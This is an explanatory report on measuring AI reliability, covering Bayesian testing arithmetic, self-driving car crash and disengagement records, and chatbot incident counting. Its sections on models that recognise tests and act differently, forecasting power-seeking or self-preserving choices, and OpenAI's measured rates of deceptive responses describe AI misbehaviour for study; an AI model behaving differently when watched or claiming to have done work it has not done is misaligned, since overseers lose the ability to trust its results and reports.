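Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. An often-cited study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, used classical statistics to show that self-driving cars must travel 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as American drivers. The rule of three gives the same figure. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

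Suppose the engineers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and were 90% confident of having achieved it. The odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of the good design, and reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The odds have to roughly double, which takes 69 million failure-free miles. If the engineers were only 10% confident, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and have to improve by a factor of 171, which would take 476 million miles.

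The comparison with RAND's figure is rough because RAND uses a classical 95% confidence level, which isn't the probability that the car meets the limit. The Bayesian 95% is that probability, but only for someone who accepts the prior.

The same formula applies to the imaginary agent. Suppose its developer designed it to delete data in no more than 1 in 100,000 tasks and wants to claim that it does so in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

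| Prior confidence that the design meets its target | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,200 |
| 50% | about 3,000 |
| 90% | about 750 |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows why developers have to justify their prior confidence. A developer who starts out 95% sure of the design can make the claim without running any tests. Sincere confidence is not enough, since builders of new rockets also believed in their designs, and nearly half of those rockets failed on their first flights.

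Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. For an agent, the equivalent might be a permission system that blocks deletions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify prior confidence strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

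The method also becomes much stricter after a failure. With 90% prior confidence and the floor that Zhao and colleagues use, one fatality in a quadrillion miles, a single fatality raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because, under the least favourable prior, a good design is now as safe as the floor allows. A fatality would be almost impossible with such a design, so it is strong evidence that the design is bad.

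This method cannot support a claim stronger than the design target, however much testing is done. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that their car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. That belief allows for the car being exactly 100 times safer, so the method cannot support a claim of 200 times, even after a trillion miles without a failure. The limit comes from the prior. The classical bound, which doesn't use a prior, keeps falling as the miles accumulate. To claim more, the engineers would need a separate reason to believe the failure rate is lower.

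### What breaks the sums for AI

These formulas all assume that the tests are independent random samples of future use and that the system does not change. AI systems can violate each of these assumptions.

Safety tests are often deliberately unrepresentative of real use, like the ones OpenAI ran on GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe this practice as common across the industry. Tests can also omit whole kinds of task. If 1% of real tasks are of a kind missing from the tests, and the agent fails 10% of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, no matter how many tests it passes.

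Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that small changes to the wording of a request, made without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose a developer writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times. If the agent handles all versions of a scenario in the same way, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. In its safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic acknowledged a problem of this kind with a set of tests that consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. Three independent tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates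 above 63%.

Failures in use can also be correlated. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A developer who uses one copy of a model to check another therefore can't multiply the two copies' failure rates to get the chance that both fail. For much the same reason, Butler and Finelli couldn't assume that separately written programs fail independently.

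Hostile users search for requests that work rather than choosing them at random, and they can share what they find. A prompt that would turn up once in a billion ordinary requests may become common within a day if somebody posts it online. Attackers can also automate repeated attempts. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Anyone making a claim about misuse therefore has to state how much effort and skill they assume the attacker will apply.

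Any change after testing requires new tests. Littlewood and Strigini could see no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without failure. A company that updates its model every month and wants to claim a failure rate below one in a million would need to run 3 million new tasks without failure every month, unless it has good reason to think the update didn't change the relevant behaviour.

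### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often detect that they are being tested, and they may then behave differently. Tests of rockets and conventional programs can also be unrealistic, but those systems don't normally detect a test and change their behaviour in response.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asking which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83, though with different transcripts and questions.

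Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores don't show how often a model would consider unprompted whether it was being tested, or act on that. Other evidence suggests that some do. Anthropic withheld the full results of the three-scenario tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company wasn't confident that its behaviour there was representative. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI has said that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

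A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore miss some cases.

A reliability claim could be much weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only 600 of 3,000 clean tests are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. If it recognises every test, running more of them adds no evidence. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, because a model may behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

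The obvious way to make tests harder for a model to recognise is to make them more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of treating the conversation as a test about as rarely as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. The method is hard to apply to agents, because the test also has to imitate the files, websites and other tools the agent would have used.

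### Forecasting rare failures from near-failures

Because a language model's answers vary between runs, a model that passes a test without failures may fail if the test is run again. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer when it produced 10,000 answers to each.

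Jones and colleagues use these near-failures to forecast how the model will behave on far more requests than the developer can test. For each request, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. This probability distinguishes a request with a 1 in 100 chance of producing the behaviour from one with a 1 in a billion chance, whereas a test that records only "no failure" treats them the same.

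The forecast relies on a pattern among the most dangerous requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among n requests. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that −ln Q(n) will often fall by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger n.

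Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability, Q, of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the forecast is as follows.

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
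| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures, yet the pattern suggests that some other requests would cause failures fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated a large pool of requests for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast with the actual worst. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000.

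The method's average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. It underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole set of requests. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake before a release because they give false reassurance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation (2026)* proposes a way to score such methods that can penalise underestimates more heavily than false alarms.

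For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of complete answers. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast fairly accurately how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options under different instructions, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

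Newer methods can measure small probabilities with less sampling. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the original's probability is about 1 in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of this size with 500 samples, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many. The method requires access to the model's internals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

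None of this yet supports a claim of one failure in a billion. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would span six. They think the method would extend that far, but they didn't have the resources to check. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't learn from failed attempts. A developer can forecast only behaviour that somebody has thought to measure.

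A forecast is therefore more useful as a warning than as a guarantee. If it predicts trouble at 100,000 requests, the developer has good reason to fix the problem before release, even if the figure is off by a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues also suggest repeating the measurements after release, when the forecast could use requests from actual users and would not have to extrapolate as far.

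## Do self-driving cars show a reliability-growth curve?

Self-driving cars improved quickly while they still had human safety drivers, at least by the measure companies had to report. Waymo now runs driverless taxis that injure people far less often per mile than human drivers do, but its injury-crash rate has changed little since 2023.

Self-driving cars are the best test of reliability growth among AI systems in use, because outsiders can often count both the failures and the miles. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report each collision within ten days and to file yearly reports of their test miles and disengagements (switches from automated to human driving during a road test). Since 2021, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies nationwide to report crashes, but it doesn't require them to publish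 their mileage. Waymo is the only driverless operator that has published enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a reliable crash rate.

### Disengagements under safety drivers

Waymo's early reports to California show fast improvement. Its cars disengaged 341 times in about 424,000 miles up to November 2015, or 0.80 times per 1,000 miles. In the year to November 2018, the rate was down to 0.09. Over the whole period, the company logged 642 disengagements in about 2.7 million miles. A power law through the first and last cumulative totals has a growth slope of about 0.65, slightly above NIST's typical range of 0.3 to 0.6.

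Zhao and colleagues fitted several software reliability-growth models to these 51 months of data. They checked how accurate each model's forecasts had been, rather than trusting any one model in advance, and used its past errors to correct later forecasts. For example, if a model has regularly predicted too few disengagements, the correction raises its next prediction. They concluded that growth models used this way could help companies plan road tests, but warned that a falling disengagement rate doesn't show that a car is getting safer.

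From December 2017, companies had to give the exact date of each disengagement. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021; journal version 2022), Hong, Min and colleagues analyzed two years of these dates from the four companies that had tested most. They fitted three standard growth curves and a flexible curve that didn't assume a particular shape, adjusting for the miles each car drove. They found reliability growth at some of the companies.

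In 2026, Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements by month. The table's last two columns give their estimate of how fast each company's rate was changing, with a 95% interval calculated from their margins of error.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
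| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

A monthly fall of 7% compounds to more than 80% over two years, and a monthly fall of 14% compounds to about 97%. Pony AI's figure is based on only 43 events, so its true rate of improvement could have been much slower. Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest disengagement rate.

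An analyst could also easily mistake noise for growth in Waymo's record. Its disengagements tended to cluster in certain months, and the counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. In a standard analysis that ignores this, the 2% monthly decline looks close to statistically significant. When Pan and colleagues widened the margins of error to allow for the clustering, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. They say the honest response is to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

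Waymo's improvement may have slowed because its engineers had already fixed the most frequent problems, as growth models predict, or because the company had moved its testing to harder roads. The monthly totals can't distinguish between these explanations or show which company had the best software. Cruise and Zoox did much of their testing in San Francisco's dense traffic, where a good system might disengage more often than a worse one would in a quiet suburb.

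### Why disengagements are a poor measure of danger

The number of disengagements depends on the safety driver as well as the car. A cautious driver who takes over early raises the count but makes a crash less likely. A company could lower its disengagement rate by telling drivers to wait longer or by choosing easier routes. Zhao and colleagues warn that judging cars by disengagements rewards companies for lowering the number rather than improving safety. They add that better software may make drivers trust the car more and pay less attention, so they miss some moments when they should take over. If a driver fails to react to a dangerous manoeuvre, it doesn't appear in the record.

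Simulation can make disengagements more informative. After a safety driver takes over, engineers can reconstruct the scene and estimate whether the car would have hit something without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) combines such simulations with real collisions from about 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona. It lists 47 collisions, 18 real and 29 simulated. This measure excludes takeovers that did not prevent a collision, but it depends on how accurately the simulation predicts what the car and other road users would have done.

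Cruise's later history shows that a disengagement curve can miss serious failures. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes Cruise's withdrawal from the market to this crash.

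The Cruise data in the table end almost four years before the crash, so nobody should have expected them to predict it. But even an up-to-date curve would probably have missed this problem. With a safety driver on board, automated driving normally ends when the car hits someone, so road tests provide little evidence of what the software would do next. Removing the driver exposed the car to situations that the earlier record didn't cover. However, one crash can't show how often Cruise's cars would have injured people or whether they were worse than human drivers overall.

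### Waymo's crashes without a driver

Driverless cars have no safety driver to take over, so crashes are the main measure of reliability. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes per mile has barely changed across three comparisons.

| Driverless miles | Record up to | Injury crashes per mile compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 80% fewer |
| About 50 million | End of 2024 | 81% fewer |
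| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 82% fewer |

The first figure comes from a study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, summarised in Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The middle one is from an independent source, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, and appears in Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The last comes from Waymo's online safety data.

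*Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026), an IIHS study, mainly compares crashes serious enough to report to the police. Companies must tell NHTSA about much smaller collisions, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which ones a person would normally have reported. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

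That result depends partly on the researchers' judgement that 22% of the reported crashes were serious enough to count. Jang gave a language model a written version of a similar rule, and it classed about 27% as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to 61%, which is still large.

A steady percentage doesn't necessarily mean a steady crash rate, because the human benchmark can change too. The study of the first 7.1 million miles included about four injury crashes, or 0.6 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 2.8. By June 2026, Waymo had had about 183 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles, and the benchmark was 3.77. Waymo's observed rate had not fallen, but with only about four early crashes, the true early rate could have been anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.4 per million miles.

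Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with rapid reliability growth. If injury crashes had followed a power law with a slope of 0.45, which fits early rocket flights fairly well, the total would have grown from four to about 30 by June 2026. Starting from ten crashes, roughly the top of the 95% range for a count of four, gives about 75, and the actual total was more than twice that.

Harder driving conditions could have hidden some improvement. The human benchmark rose by about 35% between the two studies, partly because Waymo expanded into places where people crash more often. Waymo also changed its method to give more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. If Waymo's cars had stayed the same and their crash rate had risen in proportion to the benchmark, it would have gone from 0.56 to about 0.75. The actual rate of 0.67 is about a tenth lower,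 but that difference is too small to be meaningful because the earlier rate is based on only four crashes.

The mix of cities explains even less of the change. Waymo drove most of its first 7.1 million miles around Phoenix, where its injury-crash rate over the whole record is 0.56, almost the same as in the early study. Its rates in the other four areas range from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Human rates vary much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo's percentage advantage in a city depends heavily on how dangerous human driving is there. Freeway driving can't explain the flat rate either, because Waymo leaves it out of the comparison.

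Injury crashes may be a poor measure of Waymo's software because other drivers cause many of them. About half of the 183 were front-to-rear collisions between two vehicles. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied across several companies, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. Better software can prevent some of these collisions, for instance by braking more smoothly, but can't make the driver behind pay attention. Waymo's reported advantage is 96% for injury crashes at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions. If other drivers cause a fairly constant number of crashes per mile, the overall rate will stop falling even if the software keeps improving.

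The trend is more encouraging for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. A worked example on Waymo's page uses 34 such crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By June 2026 the total was about 80, which leaves about 46 for the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. A drop this large would happen by chance well under 1% of the time. But the 34 comes from an explanation of sample sizes, not a table of results, so it may not match the current counting rules. If as few as five of those crashes no longer counted, chance could plausibly explain the drop.

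Waymo could show whether its cars are becoming more reliable by reporting crash rates separately for each period. It mostly pools all its driverless miles, on the grounds that smaller groups would give less statistical power. That is true, but the pooled rate includes older software that passengers no longer ride with. Jang (2026) points out in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that each release can change the risk abruptly. Jang's model for insurers used 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles. Even when it combined all software versions, it gave a city's own record only 12% to 46% of the weight in estimating that city's risk.

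### How large is the advantage over human drivers?

The size of Waymo's advantage also depends on how the human crash record is adjusted. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, Waymo would show about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate, and reporting varies between cities. In San Francisco, for example, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible.

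Driverless cars also have fewer people inside to injure. In Jang's study of crash types, about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers. He calculated that this explained about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes with injuries. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its advantage in airbag crashes is also 82%, which is good evidence that empty seats aren't the main explanation.

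Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The difference is too large to be chance, but three crashes are too few to show a trend. Waymo relies on police reports to identify these crashes, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. It says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

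### Did most of the improvement come before driverless service?

The injury rate may be flat because Waymo's cars did most of their improving under safety drivers. Disengagements fell by almost 90% between the first reports and 2018, and the injury-crash rate was already low when driverless service was still small. Waymo's simulations are consistent with this explanation. The 47 real and simulated collisions around Phoenix, most of them from 2019, come to nearly 8 per million miles, while Jang's count of 648 driverless crashes comes to 5.6 per million. The two counts use different definitions and cover different roads, but they don't suggest a large improvement between the two periods.

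*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares crash rates in San Francisco. Test cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as human Uber drivers, while driverless Waymo cars crashed less often than either. This could mean the software had improved by the time Waymo removed the drivers. But the figure for supervised cars combines several companies, and safety drivers prevented some crashes that the software would have caused. The driverless mileage was also about a hundredth of Uber's.

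Most of the growth should come early, because a safety driver lets a company discover failures without suffering most of their consequences. The company can then fix many of them before offering a driverless service. Waymo says it approves each software release against a set of safety criteria before using it without a driver. A company that waits until its cars are reliable will start driverless service with a low crash rate and have less room to improve. Rocket builders can't use a safety driver to discover failures, because nobody can take over a rocket just before it fails.

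This explanation fits the record better than steady, rapid growth, but the evidence is indirect because disengagements and injury crashes measure different things, and no published measure follows the same kind of failure from early testing to full driverless service. The airbag figures, if they are comparable, suggest that substantial improvement continued after 2024.

### Industry-wide rates

Two attempts to measure the whole industry reach different conclusions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that self-driving cars had 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, a fall of 43%. They filled in missing mileage values for Waymo and scaled up its total according to its share of the industry, because most companies don't publish their mileage.

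Mileage errors alone probably don't explain the whole fall, because the 2025 total would have to be about 74% too high relative to the 2024 total to cancel it. A change in reporting rules could also have contributed. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of minor crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, which would lower any count based on federal crash reports even if the cars crashed just as often. The average would also fall, without any company improving, if companies with low crash rates drove a larger share of the miles.

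Abraham and colleagues found no statistically significant trend in incidents per mile. They divided the number of incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database by the miles that companies reported to California between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate declined, but chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong about 27% of the time.

This result is weak evidence that reliability stayed the same, because a real improvement could easily go undetected in these data. The database contained only 75 incidents from more than ten years, and most months had none. Its monthly counts correlated only weakly (0.12) with the collisions that companies had to report to California. The California mileage covers testing, so it leaves out much of the commercial driving that grew during those years.

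Other driverless operators' records are even harder to interpret. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, including cars with safety drivers. Without matching mileage, these counts can't show which company was safer or whether either improved. Waymo's low crash rate therefore can't support a claim about self-driving cars in general.

### Failures that only appeared in use

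Recalls show some of the defects that remained after Waymo removed the safety drivers. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and Waymo's software had wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo recalled the software two months later, again in June 2024 after a car drove into a utility pole in an alley, and again in May 2025 over collisions with gates and chains.

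In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Austin's school district had counted 19 such cases since the start of the school year, some after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. By the end of 2025, Waymo's vehicles had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver.

A car that illegally passes a school bus usually doesn't hit anyone, so this failure hardly affects the crash rate. The Austin cases came to light because the buses had cameras. The right measure of exposure to this failure is how often a car met a stopped school bus, not mileage, since millions of miles driven at night or during the summer holidays would provide almost no evidence about it. Waymo's published safety data don't include the number of these encounters.

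A software recall can repair every car in the fleet within days, which is an advantage over fixing a mechanical fault. But the Austin cases after the update show that a company can't assume a repair has worked. It needs to count how many stopped school buses its cars meet after the update, and how many they pass.

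## Do chatbots and AI agents show a reliability-growth curve?

Public records don't show a reliability-growth curve for chatbots or AI agents, mainly because outsiders rarely know how much people use each version or how often it fails. The few failure rates that developers have published fell from one version to the next. Tests that give successive models the same tasks show large gains in accuracy and smaller gains in other qualities, such as consistency. A new model can also fail in ways its predecessor didn't.

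### Incident reports without a count of uses

The two best-known public collections of AI failures both draw on news reports. The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to Abraham and colleagues. The other is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

The number of reports in such a collection depends on how often AI systems fail per use, how much people use them, and what share of failures reaches the news. The table shows this for an imaginary assistant.

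| | Uses | Failures | Failure rate | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 200 | 1 in 5,000 | 10% | 20 |
| Year 2 | 4 million | 400 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 40 |
| Year 2, with more press interest | 4 million | 400 | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 80 |

Reports double in the second year although the assistant fails half as often per use. If the press also becomes more interested, reports quadruple. Reports may also fall once journalists get bored with chatbot mistakes, even if the chatbots are getting worse.

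Incident reports also arrive late. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days, so a chart can show too few incidents in the most recent months.

Duplicate entries can also inflate incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general danger, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

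In their search of the AI Incident Database, they used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each entry described. The estimates totaled 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

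### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for dealing with these problems. The analyst writes a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and what period the question covers. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods. If harm grows more slowly than exposure, harm per use is falling.

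The estimates can come from an authoritative count, several partial sources combined, or experts. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no answer. Otherwise, the analyst puts the result into one of four categories: "escalating" if harm per use and exposure are both rising, "receding" if both are falling, "mitigating" if only exposure is rising, and "concentrating" if only harm per use is rising.

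Their main example concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Nobody publishes that number, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from partial sources. They started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, the share of them in the US (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic, which gave about 34 million weekly American chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to all chatbots.

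The estimated share of undesired responses is based on OpenAI's test results on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The estimate is roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% after GPT-5 arrived in August, and 8% after an update in October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
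| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell by almost half, so the trend was classified as mitigating. A simulation tested this classification by assuming that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gave a 59% chance that the trend was mitigating, a 10% chance that it was escalating, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive.

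The simulation varies harm and exposure independently, but Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. Overestimating the number of users would raise both totals by the same proportion and leave the rate unchanged, so the result depends mostly on the share of bad responses, for which the evidence is weak. OpenAI's test used conversations that were hard to handle well, so a 60% share of bad responses is probably too high for ordinary ones, as are the millions of bad responses in the table. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT, whose share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. Chatbots that play fictional characters, which are popular with teenagers, may behave quite differently.

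Annual totals also don't show the reversal within 2025. On the same assumptions, undesired responses would have risen from about 130,000 in January 2024 to roughly 600,000 in July 2025, then fallen to about 130,000 by December, when Americans were using chatbots seven times as much as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a spike followed by a reversal as a steady change.

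Two different growth curves fit the first two failure rates, 60% and 20%. If each version cuts the rate to a third of the previous one, the third version should fail 6.7% of the time, while a power law predicts 10.5%. The observed 8% lies between these predictions, so it doesn't settle which curve is right. But for a tenth version, the first curve predicts one bad response in about 33,000 difficult conversations and the power law predicts one in 64.

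### What the reporting laws will supply

New laws will produce more incident reports but probably won't add much to the public record. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the rules as of May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems; providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents |
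| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A few developers of the most advanced models | Much the same as in California |

The EU reports go to different authorities, which may investigate each incident but have no duty to combine or publish the reports. The Act's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. California and New York don't require developers to publish their reports. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with reporting rules specific to AI.

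These laws may bring rare and severe failures to a regulator's attention. A regulator can act on a report that a model escaped its developer's control without knowing how many times people have used the model. But estimating a growth curve requires that number, which a count of reported incidents doesn't include. The EU also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, which could produce data on ordinary use. However, neither the Act nor its code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how providers should analyse the data, so two companies' failure rates might not be comparable.

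Pan and colleagues suggest public registries that record how many copies of a system are in use, how many hours it has run, or how many tool calls it has completed. Until such registries exist, they would use incident reports to learn what causes failures, not to calculate failure rates.

### Failure rates in real traffic and the timing of recalls

A developer can calculate failure rates from its own logs. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its October update had cut undesired responses on several mental-health topics by 65% to 80% in real traffic. The fall from 20% to 8% on the difficult self-harm test is a 60% reduction, which is roughly in line with that estimate. But OpenAI published only the percentage reduction for real traffic, so readers can't work out how many undesired responses remained.

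When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it did publish absolute rates for another failure, deceptive responses, such as those in which the model claims to have done something it hasn't. On conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI judged 4.8% of responses from its earlier reasoning model, o3, to be deceptive, compared with 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning model. This is close to what a growth analysis needs, because it applies one definition of failure to two successive systems in realistic use. But it provides only two data points, and OpenAI chose which failure to measure and whether to publish the result, which a developer has less reason to do when the rate has risen.

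AI medical devices have no public count of uses either, but their recalls can be timed from the date the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device for sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

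That pattern, with many recalls early and fewer later, can come from reliability growth or from a constant risk. Suppose 300 devices have been on sale for one year and 100 for five years, and companies recall 10% of them every year. There will be 40 recalls in a device's first year and 40 in later years, although the risk never changed. The FDA has cleared AI devices at a rising rate, so many of the 950 had been on sale for only a short time. To measure growth, an analyst would have to divide the recalls at each age by the number of devices that had reached that age.

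Recalls are also an uneven measure of failure. The 60 devices averaged three recalls each, but a few products with many recalls can make up most of such a count. A recall's date shows when the company acted, which may be long after the first patient received a wrong result. Widely used devices also have far more chances to reveal a fault than rarely used ones.

### Fifteen models on the same tasks

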